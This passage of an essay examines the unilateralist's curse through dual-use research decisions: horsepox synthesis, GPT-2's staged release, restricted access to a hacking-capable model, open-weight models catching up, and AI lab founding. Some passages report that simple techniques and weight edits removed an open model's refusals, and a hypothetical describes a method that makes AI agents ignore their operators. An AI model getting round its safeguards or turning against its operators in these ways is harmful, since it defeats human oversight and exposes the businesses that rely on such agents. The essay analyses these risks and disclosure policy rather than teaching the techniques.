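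Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether synthesizing horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined one scientist out of 100 deciding to pursue research that everyone should avoid. The Browser's *Horsepox, Paranoia, Nathan Myhrvold, Opiates, Deer*, a digest of recommended articles, quotes his complaint that the curse leaves such decisions to "the most optimistic outlier".

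Experts disagreed about how much the paper would help someone make smallpox. Inglesby quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the World Health Organization (WHO) on smallpox research, as saying that the paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) defend their experiment, arguing that talented scientists could get the knowledge from earlier publications and that the work still takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. In *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall agree that such experiments will remain difficult even after publication.

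Noyce and Evans's two points cover the most talented people, who don't need the paper, and the untrained, who can't use it. Neither point covers people who could follow a worked example but couldn't devise one. The disagreement is about how many of these people there are and whether any would want to make smallpox. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Publishing a piece does the most harm when that piece is the hardest to find and attackers can already get the others.

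Michigan Public (2018) reported that Seth Lederman, a pharmaceutical executive, wanted horsepox because he hoped it would make a safer smallpox vaccine. But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already had a natural strain, which Inglesby reports it would have been willing to share. The team may still have preferred to make its own, since Noyce and Evans mention that synthesis also gave them "commercial freedom to operate". Inglesby adds that testing the virus as a vaccine didn't require publishing the method, so even someone who approved of the experiment could reasonably have opposed the paper.

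Accounts differ on whether the team consulted enough people. Noyce and Evans write that they told WHO about their research interests, obtained their university's approval, paid attention to strict safety rules and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. Inglesby objects that Evans sat on WHO's smallpox research committee, yet the committee didn't hear about the work until it was finished. Both accounts can be true, because the team could have told WHO about its interests without asking whether to go ahead. Evans himself thought the authorities might not have fully appreciated the significance of his work, and approval is a weak check when reviewers depend on the applicant to recognise the danger.

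Several scientists and public health experts wrote to the publisher to argue against publication. The publisher replied that its own committee had reviewed the paper and that it would publish it. It didn't release the committee's deliberations, so other journals couldn't learn from them.

Horsepox is therefore a plausible but imperfect example of the curse. One team could act alone, and the paper would have had much the same effect whoever had published it. But it isn't clear how many other teams had considered the experiment and rejected it as too dangerous, and the project had a commercial sponsor, Tonix Pharmaceuticals. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, noted that nobody seemed to care. Perhaps the horsepox paper had already made it public that such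 a virus could be synthesised.

### When secrecy and protest backfire

People who object publicly to a dangerous paper can spread its dangerous information further. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) describes how the horsepox paper led to press coverage that spelled out what the methods made possible. Lewis and colleagues warn that attackers also learn from a public row which approaches experts fear most, and that the attention rewards authors who want notoriety. They cite al-Qaeda's bioweapons programme, which the group started in response to American worries about bioterrorism. A private letter to an editor, like those the horsepox critics sent, carries less of this risk than a newspaper campaign.

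Once a method is public, defenders can still try to control the materials. Noyce and Evans think that companies that make DNA already screen orders well for dangerous sequences. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* disagrees sharply, arguing that the screening system doesn't cover most firms and can't reliably stop someone assembling a pandemic virus. If that is right, "regulate the product, not the knowledge" was poor reassurance in 2018.

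Withholding can also leave a mistake uncorrected. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases so that nobody could use it to make a weapon, which also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than the first team had thought, and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Lewis and colleagues think wider disclosure might have been safer in this case, partly because a toxin is hard to turn into a weapon of mass casualties. They would want stronger reasons to disclose the mousepox result, where the worst outcome was vaccine-resistant smallpox.

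Bird flu presented a harder choice. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands altered the H5N1 strain to make it contagious in a mammal, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group showed by a different method that it could probably spread between people. A US government advisory board recommended against publishing either paper. In *The fight over flu*, Henderson (2012), who had led the campaign against smallpox, called H5N1 a potential hazard far more serious than any people had ever known. Supporters of publication answered that health workers needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. Lewis and colleagues treat nature as one of the "bad actors" here. Publishing the mutations helps against a natural pandemic but makes a deliberate one easier. They suggest looking for a compromise, such as giving the details only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked.

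### The warning about mirror life

Scientists warned about mirror life in December 2024, before anyone had a dangerous organism to describe. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Immune systems often fail to recognise such molecules, so an escaped strain might cause lethal infections in many species, including humans.

A group of 38 scientists published the warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. According to the Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the group included experts in immunology, ecology and biosecurity as well as leading researchers in the relevant fields. Several had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. Common Dreams reported that one of them, Kate Adamala, gave up her work towards a mirror cell.

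This is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. People who might have taken the action pooled their evidence with outsiders who knew about its dangers, then reached a joint view. But the warning also told the world about a possible weapon. The long delay before anyone could build one made the disclosure easier to justify. The J. Craig Venter Institute's release *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (JCVI, 2024) put the capability at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Attackers can do little with the idea for now, and governments and funders can use the time to make rules.

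Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing the creation of mirror life is proving difficult even though almost every expert opposes it. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs, so scientists have to decide where legitimate research should stop, and a single laboratory that draws the line in the wrong place could make prevention fail. Some of the people who warned about mirror life acknowledge in Think Global Health that self-restraint won't work for long without durable policy.

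### Who gains from published AI research?

In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the company responsible can write a fix and send it to users. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that AI researchers can't assume the same about their own work. The balance depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and can use it, and on whether defenders can find a solution and get people to adopt it. A method for imitating voices, for example, exploits people's trust in what they hear, which no company can fix with a patch.

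The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, took a much stricter position in 2018. It chose to keep most of its new results private because it worried that its ideas might help others build powerful AI sooner. Staff could explicitly decide to release a result, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety, but they had to justify publishing it rather than withholding it. The policy bound only MIRI, and outside researchers couldn't check or build on the unpublished results.

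Hobbhahn and Chan proposed something less drastic in their 2023 essay *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs, may help people detect dangerous behaviour, but it may also suggest ways to make networks more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan think there is no general answer, and recommend publishing work widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities and first circulating riskier work among a few trusted people and organisations. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish make a related point about biology, where telling one key researcher can sometimes achieve almost all the benefit of sharing an idea and avoid most of the risk.

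By 2025 the large AI conferences asked authors to consider misuse but left most of the judgment to them. NeurIPS used a checklist covering harmful effects and safeguards for high-risk data and models, and ICML required a statement on the work's wider impact. These requirements can remind authors of a danger they had overlooked, but they do much less when an author has considered the danger and underestimated it, which is the error behind the curse.

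Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold results. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made publication harder and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The researchers described this largely as an effort to protect the company's competitive position. Whether a company withholds a result for safety or profit, outsiders can't test it, other groups waste time and money repeating the work, and the company can go on using it. If the most careful academics stop publishing while companies continue the research in private, the companies gain an advantage and nobody outside them can judge the danger.

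### How to decide

A researcher with a worrying result can ask four questions, preferably before drafting the paper:

1. How many others have the result, and did any of them decide not to publish it?
2. How soon is someone else likely to publish it, and could defenders do anything useful before then?
3. Which details would help attackers, and which would help defenders?
4. Who could give an independent opinion without making the secret much less safe?

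Suppose a university researcher discovers a cheap way to make AI agents from several companies ignore their operators' instructions. Criminals could use it to steal data from businesses that rely on these agents. She knows of about ten groups with the skills to find it. None has published it, but she doesn't know whether they have looked for it, so their silence is weak evidence against publishing. If a friend at one of those groups tells her that the group found it last year and kept it private, she should find out why before doing anything else.

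She guesses that each group has a 10% chance of publishing the method in the next year. If so, there is a 65% chance that at least one will, so permanent secrecy is a poor plan. But the chance that someone will publish within three months is only about 23%. If the companies can fix the problem in that time, a short delay will probably protect their customers. If they need six months, the chance that someone else publishes first rises to about 41%. In that case, she might ask the companies to warn customers or restrict the agents' access to sensitive data in the meantime.

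Attackers and defenders need somewhat different information. The companies need the full method to reproduce the attack and test their fixes. Their customers need to know that the agents are unreliable and which uses are unsafe. Other scientists need enough evidence to check the claim, though the researcher could let a few of them run the test instead of publishing instructions. An unskilled criminal would benefit most from working code, which is the part the public needs least.

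The researcher could seek advice from the companies' security teams, who have to know anyway, and from one or two experienced colleagues with no stake in the paper. The companies shouldn't decide alone, because they may want to hide an embarrassing flaw. She could ask each adviser for a written estimate of the benefits and harms before telling them what she thinks. She and her advisers should also agree on a publication date and on who can postpone it.

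If her advisers think the companies can fix the flaw, she can give the companies three months to do so and then publish her findings without the code. The decision is harder if there is no fix, or if many people run copies of the affected models that nobody can update. Publishing the method would then help criminals for years, but if she said nothing, businesses would keep trusting agents that anyone who rediscovered the method could turn against them. She could publish a warning without the method, but that would tell other researchers, and some criminals, that there is something to find, so someone else would probably publish the method sooner.

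## What happens when one developer releases a model that others withheld?

Once one developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, anyone can use it, so the other developers' restraint has only delayed access. For AI that can break into computer systems, the delay has recently been about four to seven months. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on what defenders do with the time.

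### Why nobody can take open weights back

A company with a closed model runs it on servers it controls. It can monitor customers' use, block dangerous requests, ban users, improve the safeguards when someone finds a way round them, or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. Anyone can copy the files, pass them on and run them on a private machine.

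Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but users can often get past the refusals or remove them. V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, occasionally refused the hacking tasks that AISI set it, so the testers asked again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. They were writing for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI had a similar experience with other open models. Anthropic's researchers also altered GLM-5.3's weights. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, this weakened the model's refusals but preserved most of its normal abilities.

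A paper describing a dangerous method is useful only to readers who can carry it out, whereas a model can do much of the work for its users.

### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet and could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version for now because it was worried about malicious uses.

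OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) describes how this *staged release* left time between versions to study the risks and benefits.

People argued from the start about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) defended the decision, arguing that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard presented arguments for release because he thought that side had received little careful attention, though he didn't claim to know which side was right.

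Meanwhile, other people were building the model themselves. One was Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, who described his work in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019). He planned to release his copy and announced this in advance, which gave others time to object. Their arguments persuaded him not to. Readers discussed the episode at length in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019).

By then Leahy doubted that his copy was as good as the original. But he reasoned in *Addendum* (2019) that someone could use it to build a better one with much less computing power. He also thought that releasing it would undermine his wider argument that AI developers should get used to holding back before anyone built something truly dangerous.

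OpenAI had withheld the full-sized GPT-2, but in August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of their own copy. With colleagues, they argued in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that OpenAI's strategy worked only if such models were hard to replicate. Neither student had a background in language modelling, so their success was good evidence that GPT-2 was not hard to replicate.

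OpenAI published the full model in November. By then other developers had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

#### Was this the unilateralist's curse?

GPT-2 fits the five questions fairly well. One group was enough to make the full model public, and it hardly mattered which one, provided its copy was good. Other groups clearly could have done so, since OpenAI knew of five that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI* (2019). Some of them also chose a staged release. If each of five groups had an independent 20% chance of publishing immediately, the chance that at least one would do so was 67%.

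The developers' errors were only partly independent, because they had all seen OpenAI's warning and could follow the public debate. Their aims also differed slightly. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* (2019) reports that Gokaslan and Cohen also wanted to prove that people outside elite laboratories could build such a model.

Even if releasing the full GPT-2 early was a mistake, it was probably a small one, because OpenAI had already published a version half the size and planned to publish the full one within months. Slight harms are the easiest to misjudge, so it isn't surprising that someone released the model early. Leahy's restraint couldn't prevent that, but it showed that consulting people before acting can change a would-be unilateralist's mind.

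The feared harm from GPT-2 doesn't seem to have happened. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that it had found no malicious use of the versions it had released, and no serious harm has come to light since. Machine-written spam did become common, but years later and with far better models. Jack Clark, who worked on the original announcement, said in 2024 that he had come to see a big problem with using imagined future risks to justify present policies, because it is hard to tell how severe the effects will be (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still stood by OpenAI's recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

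The lack of harm doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong to wait, since the company knew less in February than it did by November. Finding out took nine months, during which researchers had to manage with smaller versions. But anyone who took the warning as a confident prediction had reason to trust the next warning less.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta released the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies spread beyond Meta's control.

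This kind of access creates a new unilateralist situation, because anyone who receives the files can release them. If 1,000 people have the weights and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is 63%. Vetting can lower each person's chance of leaking, but every new recipient raises the overall chance. Meta itself published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download that July.

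### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic avoided this problem in April 2026 when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Selected organisations could use the model through Anthropic or a cloud provider, but they didn't receive the weights. An organisation could still misuse the model, but Anthropic could revoke its access.

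Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and extends access to the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million of free use. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw, in video software, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

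Anthropic worried less about Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws than about its ability to turn them into working attacks and combine several such steps. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that this was a main reason for restricting the model. Anthropic planned to let defenders repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agreed that the restriction seemed necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

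Anthropic did not withhold the underlying technology for long. According to mythos.one, a personal website about the models, Anthropic put a related model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale on 9 June, with safeguards that send risky requests to a weaker model. In October, Anthropic also widened access to the hacking abilities through three tiers for security professionals. A company that keeps a model's weights private can loosen its restrictions gradually and tighten them again if something goes wrong.

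### How long does restraint last?

OpenAI matched some of Mythos Preview's capabilities almost immediately. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made exceptionally large jumps in AISI's hacking tests in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, and that AISI took this as a sign that the progress wasn't limited to one family of models.

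Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, judged Mythos Preview still much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits, the programs or methods that take advantage of a flaw. In any case, GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so its release meant that two companies had to be careful rather than one. Only an open model with these abilities would let anyone use them without safeguards.

Several organisations have estimated how long that takes by finding the earlier closed models that each new open model matches. In July 2026, AISI compared open and closed models on 70 separate hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also simulated an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released just under seven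 months before it.

*Open-weight models* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adds a newer figure for hacking, based on GLM-5.3. The table shows these figures alongside Epoch's estimate for general ability.

| Source | What it measured | How far open models trailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, tests of models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
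| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap can also be much larger than average in the most dangerous skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had overtaken GLM-5.2, was still far behind the leading American models at building exploits.

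GLM-5.3 then closed most of that gap with Mythos Preview on at least one test. When Anthropic gave each model 410 attempts to exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. Z.ai first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. It published the weights after two weeks of testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). This was about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

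Fasano and colleagues concluded that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in open form. Epoch's broader measure suggests their conclusion was slightly premature. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models when it came out in August, it matched those of January or February, which came before Mythos Preview. Either way, Anthropic's restraint delayed open access to these capabilities by months rather than years.

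Open models remained close behind restricted ones in November. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026), relaying a report in *Wired*, describes a test in which models tried to break into simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model completed 81% of the objectives and a downloadable DeepSeek model 73%. The gap was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, where the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21. But an attempt with the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's.

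### Is a few months' delay worth having?

Withholding a model may seem pointless if criminals will get the same abilities in five months anyway, because the harm still happens and people with good uses for the model have to do without it in the meantime. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, came close to this view in autumn 2026. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of disaster, and inferred that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April.

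Lambert was less sure by the end of October, after a wave of critical flaws had come to light in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He still thinks people will manage, partly because a real attack needs more than a working exploit. For example, an attacker who can take over a browser still has to get victims to visit the right web page.

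But GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months repairing software with the help of Mythos Preview, which weakens his comparison. If little went wrong in September, the danger may have been exaggerated, or the delay may have worked. We can't tell from GLM-5.3 alone what would have happened in April.

There is better evidence that defenders used the time. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mozilla used the model to test its Firefox browser, and the model found ways out of the "sandbox", the barrier that stops a malicious web page from taking over the rest of the browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the usual automated method, which feeds a program unexpected input, rarely finds such flaws.

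A study described in a post that Mediafax reproduces tried to measure the effect of early access on 13 large American companies. They disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from the record of 267 Chinese technology companies without access. But Anthropic chose the 13, and they may have differed from the Chinese companies in other ways. Compared with 26 large companies from outside China, they disclosed about 40% more. The study counted disclosed flaws and didn't measure how many attacks the companies prevented.

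A flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. *A year to fix security*, a programmer's blog post, calls installation the hard part. If defenders repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month, they will have repaired 56% after five months. But if only half of users have installed the updates by then, attackers lose just 28% of their opportunities.

Fixes can even help attackers. The code for a Firefox fix is public before the update reaches users, so anyone can study it to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Finding flaws faster is therefore much less useful if updates reach people as slowly as before.

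The case for delaying release is fairly strong for hacking, because defenders can fix a flaw permanently, provided the fixes are installed. It is weaker for dangers that nobody can fix in a few months. If a model helped people make a biological weapon, for instance, five months might not be enough time to develop a vaccine.

### The case for open release

A developer that withholds a model also decides who gets protection first. Glasswing's named partners are mostly large American companies, including one bank, and Chinese firms can't take part. A hospital or small software company outside the programme has to rely on others to fix the software it uses. If a few companies keep the best models to themselves, they also gain power over everyone who depends on those models.

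Open weights spread that power. AISI notes that people can run an open model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. Independent researchers can examine how it works and do some kinds of safety research that are impossible without the weights. Competition from open models also gives people cheaper alternatives. One long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

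Defenders also benefit from such releases. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

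These arguments are strongest when similar abilities are already available, because one more open model adds little danger and may bring more competition and scrutiny. They are weakest for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, because nobody can take it back after release.

### When developers don't share an aim

A company that publishes weights to win customers, or to help its country catch up, doesn't have the shared aim that the unilateralist's curse assumes. It may have judged the risks correctly and decided that the benefits to itself matter more, so a better estimate of the danger to everyone wouldn't change its decision. (Competition between laboratories is the subject of the next section.)

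Companies that withhold models have mixed motives as well. Anthropic presented Project Glasswing as a way to protect the world's software, but also called the new hacking abilities a reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. A Chinese developer might reasonably suspect that the Americans are holding back to preserve their advantage rather than for the common good. Their restraint would then be much weaker evidence that release would be harmful.

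Rules could bind developers who don't share an aim, but The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for checking hacking risks covers certain closed models and apparently leaves out open ones. Nobody can reverse the release of an open model.

Even so, Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3, so it evidently saw some value in delay. Persuading such a developer to wait three months might be easier than persuading it never to publish, especially if hospitals and banks in its own country run the software that needs fixing.

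## Is founding another AI lab a case of the curse?

Founding an AI lab is only partly a case of the unilateralist's curse, because the good or harm a lab does depends on who runs it. But every would-be founder has to estimate how much damage another competitor would do, and the curse applies more fully to that estimate.

The argument for calling it the curse is that many people could found a frontier lab, or at least raise money for one. Many of them think the technology could be catastrophic, and most of those stay at a university, advise a government or take a job at an existing company instead. The few who go ahead are the ones most confident that their own lab would make things safer, and they don't need the other worried people to agree. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, draws a comparison with the oil industry in Transformer's *The AI safety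 movement needs normies*. He suggests that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

### What the founders said

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. His answer was "almost definitely not". He thought that if AI was going to be developed anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. *OpenAI email archives* includes the message, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

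The public announcement that December was less pointed. OpenAI (2015) described a non-profit with no need to make money. It argued that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In Future of Life Institute's *Inside OpenAI*, an early interview, a team member said that incentives don't necessarily match what is good for humanity, and that OpenAI was building in better incentives from the start.

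OpenAI's founders privately worried a lot about one rival, Google's DeepMind. Musk told colleagues in February 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. During talks in 2017 about turning OpenAI into a company, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever agreed with Musk that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship". They concluded that, for the same reason, nobody should design a company in which Musk could become a dictator. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

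OpenAI (2024) reports, in an account written to support its side of the lawsuit, that Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control. The others refused, and he left the board in 2018. He started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

After leaving OpenAI, Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. They have argued that powerful AI is probably coming whatever they do, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier, and that some safety research requires access to the most capable models. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build only a safe system far more capable than people and to protect that work from short-term commercial pressure. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 with promises to share research and keep a high standard of safety.

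Some of the newer labs don't make the "safer than the others" argument in this form. Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, a non-profit also founded in 2025, aims to build AI that explains the world without acting in it, so Bengio is offering a different product as well as a more careful team. Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which was getting started in 2026, mainly because he thinks today's language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He has long dismissed fears of extinction, so he isn't one of the worried founders the argument describes.

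In May 2026, after 11 days of testimony and arguments, the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. It therefore didn't rule on whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's founding mission, as Michigan Public reported. The emails are still useful evidence of what the founders told each other before they had a court case to win.

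### How well does the model fit?

A founder can't act alone the way the HIV scientist could. Sutskever guessed in July 2017 that the hardware for AGI would cost up to $10 billion. Investors and recruits therefore have to agree, and they might work as a check, much as drug trials do for the malaria researcher. But a founder needs only a few enthusiasts. Suppose each of 50 investors independently has a 10% chance of saying yes, and three are enough. The founder will succeed 89% of the time, even though each investor would probably refuse. Investors are also mostly judging whether the lab will make money rather than whether the world needs it.

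The number of other people who could have founded such a lab is hard to estimate. Few people have the reputation to raise enough money, and those who held back may have done so because nobody offered them funding, rather than because they lacked confidence.

Founders' errors aren't independent either. Transformer reports that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, and the people behind Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab had all helped to found or run OpenAI. If they agree that a safety-minded lab is a good idea, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

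The harm from founding labs also accumulates, which the model doesn't allow for. Once one scientist has revealed the HIV variant, a second disclosure changes almost nothing, but each new lab gives the existing ones another rival. A would-be founder's choice therefore matters even if somebody else goes ahead, so the decisive case isn't the only one to think about.

The most serious mismatch between the model and lab founding is that Bostrom and colleagues assume an action has the same value whoever takes it, while a founder who claims to be more careful than the others denies this. The founder's claim may be true, since if ten people could start a lab, one of them would run it most safely. But all ten could believe they are that person, and then at least nine would be wrong.

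### How selection inflates the winner's estimate

Suppose ten people are thinking of founding a lab. They differ in how safely they would run it, and those differences follow a bell curve with an average of zero. Each of them estimates their own advantage over the average, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The table compares the advantage the most confident of the ten believes they have with the advantage that person actually has on average.

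| Spread of real differences between founders | Advantage the most confident founder believes in | Real advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.54 | 0 |
| Half as large as the errors | 1.72 | 0.34 |
| As large as the errors | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| Twice as large as the errors | 3.44 | 2.75 |

So if founders really differ in how safe they would be, the most confident one is probably safer than average, but by less than they think. If the differences are as large as the errors, the right correction is to halve the founder's estimate of how much safer they are than average. The correction doesn't depend on the number of rivals, because their decision to hold back is no evidence of how careful this founder would be. The charity dinner in the auction example is similar, since it can be worth more to one bidder than to another.

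A new lab also has a cost that is roughly the same whoever starts it. It bids for scarce researchers and gives every other lab a reason to hurry. Everyone is trying to estimate the same fact here, as the dealers do with the diamond. If nine capable people looked at the race and decided that another lab would make it too much worse, the tenth should take that seriously. (Some of the nine may simply have doubted their own ability, which makes their restraint harder to read.)

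Suppose this shared harm is 1.5 units, and each person estimates it with another independent error of the same size as before. The real differences between founders are again as large as the errors. If each person founds a lab whenever they believe their advantage exceeds the harm, at least one of the ten will do so 88% of the time. Those who go ahead expect to do 0.96 units of net good on average, but actually do 0.68 units of net harm. Half of this gap comes from overrating their own advantage and half from underrating the harm.

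About one in five of these founders is right that their lab does more good than harm. In half of all such groups, at least one of the ten would run such a lab. A rule that nobody who fears AI may ever found a lab would prevent those labs as well as the harmful ones.

### A bias that founders share

Profit and status push would-be founders in the same direction. Starting a successful frontier lab can make someone very rich and famous, which makes it appealing to believe that the world needs another one.

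Some of OpenAI's early recruits took large pay cuts to join, which suggests that money wasn't the only motive. Control clearly mattered to the founders, and Brockman and Sutskever complained to Altman that they couldn't understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him. One reader of the archive suspects that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they would do it much better than anyone else. If so, they would have found some reason to start a lab however trustworthy Google's leaders were, and would put little sincere effort into joining someone else's project to improve it.

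Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is right. Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, points out in Transformer that it is hard to know how far to trust people's stated motives when acting on those motives has the same results as deliberately seeking power.

A vote among would-be founders wouldn't remove this bias, because they all share it. Suppose five of them vote on a lab worth −1, and ambition leads each to overrate it by 1.5 on average. A majority will approve it 83% of the time. A single outsider with the same information and nothing to gain would approve it only 16% of the time, so consulting one disinterested adviser would help a founder far more than consulting four fellow founders.

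The emails contain one piece of outside advice. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out, warned Musk that making AI open source might increase the danger to the world, and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied the same morning that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing its science was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". They may have discussed it further in person, but neither of them reconsidered the lab itself in the written exchange.

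### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

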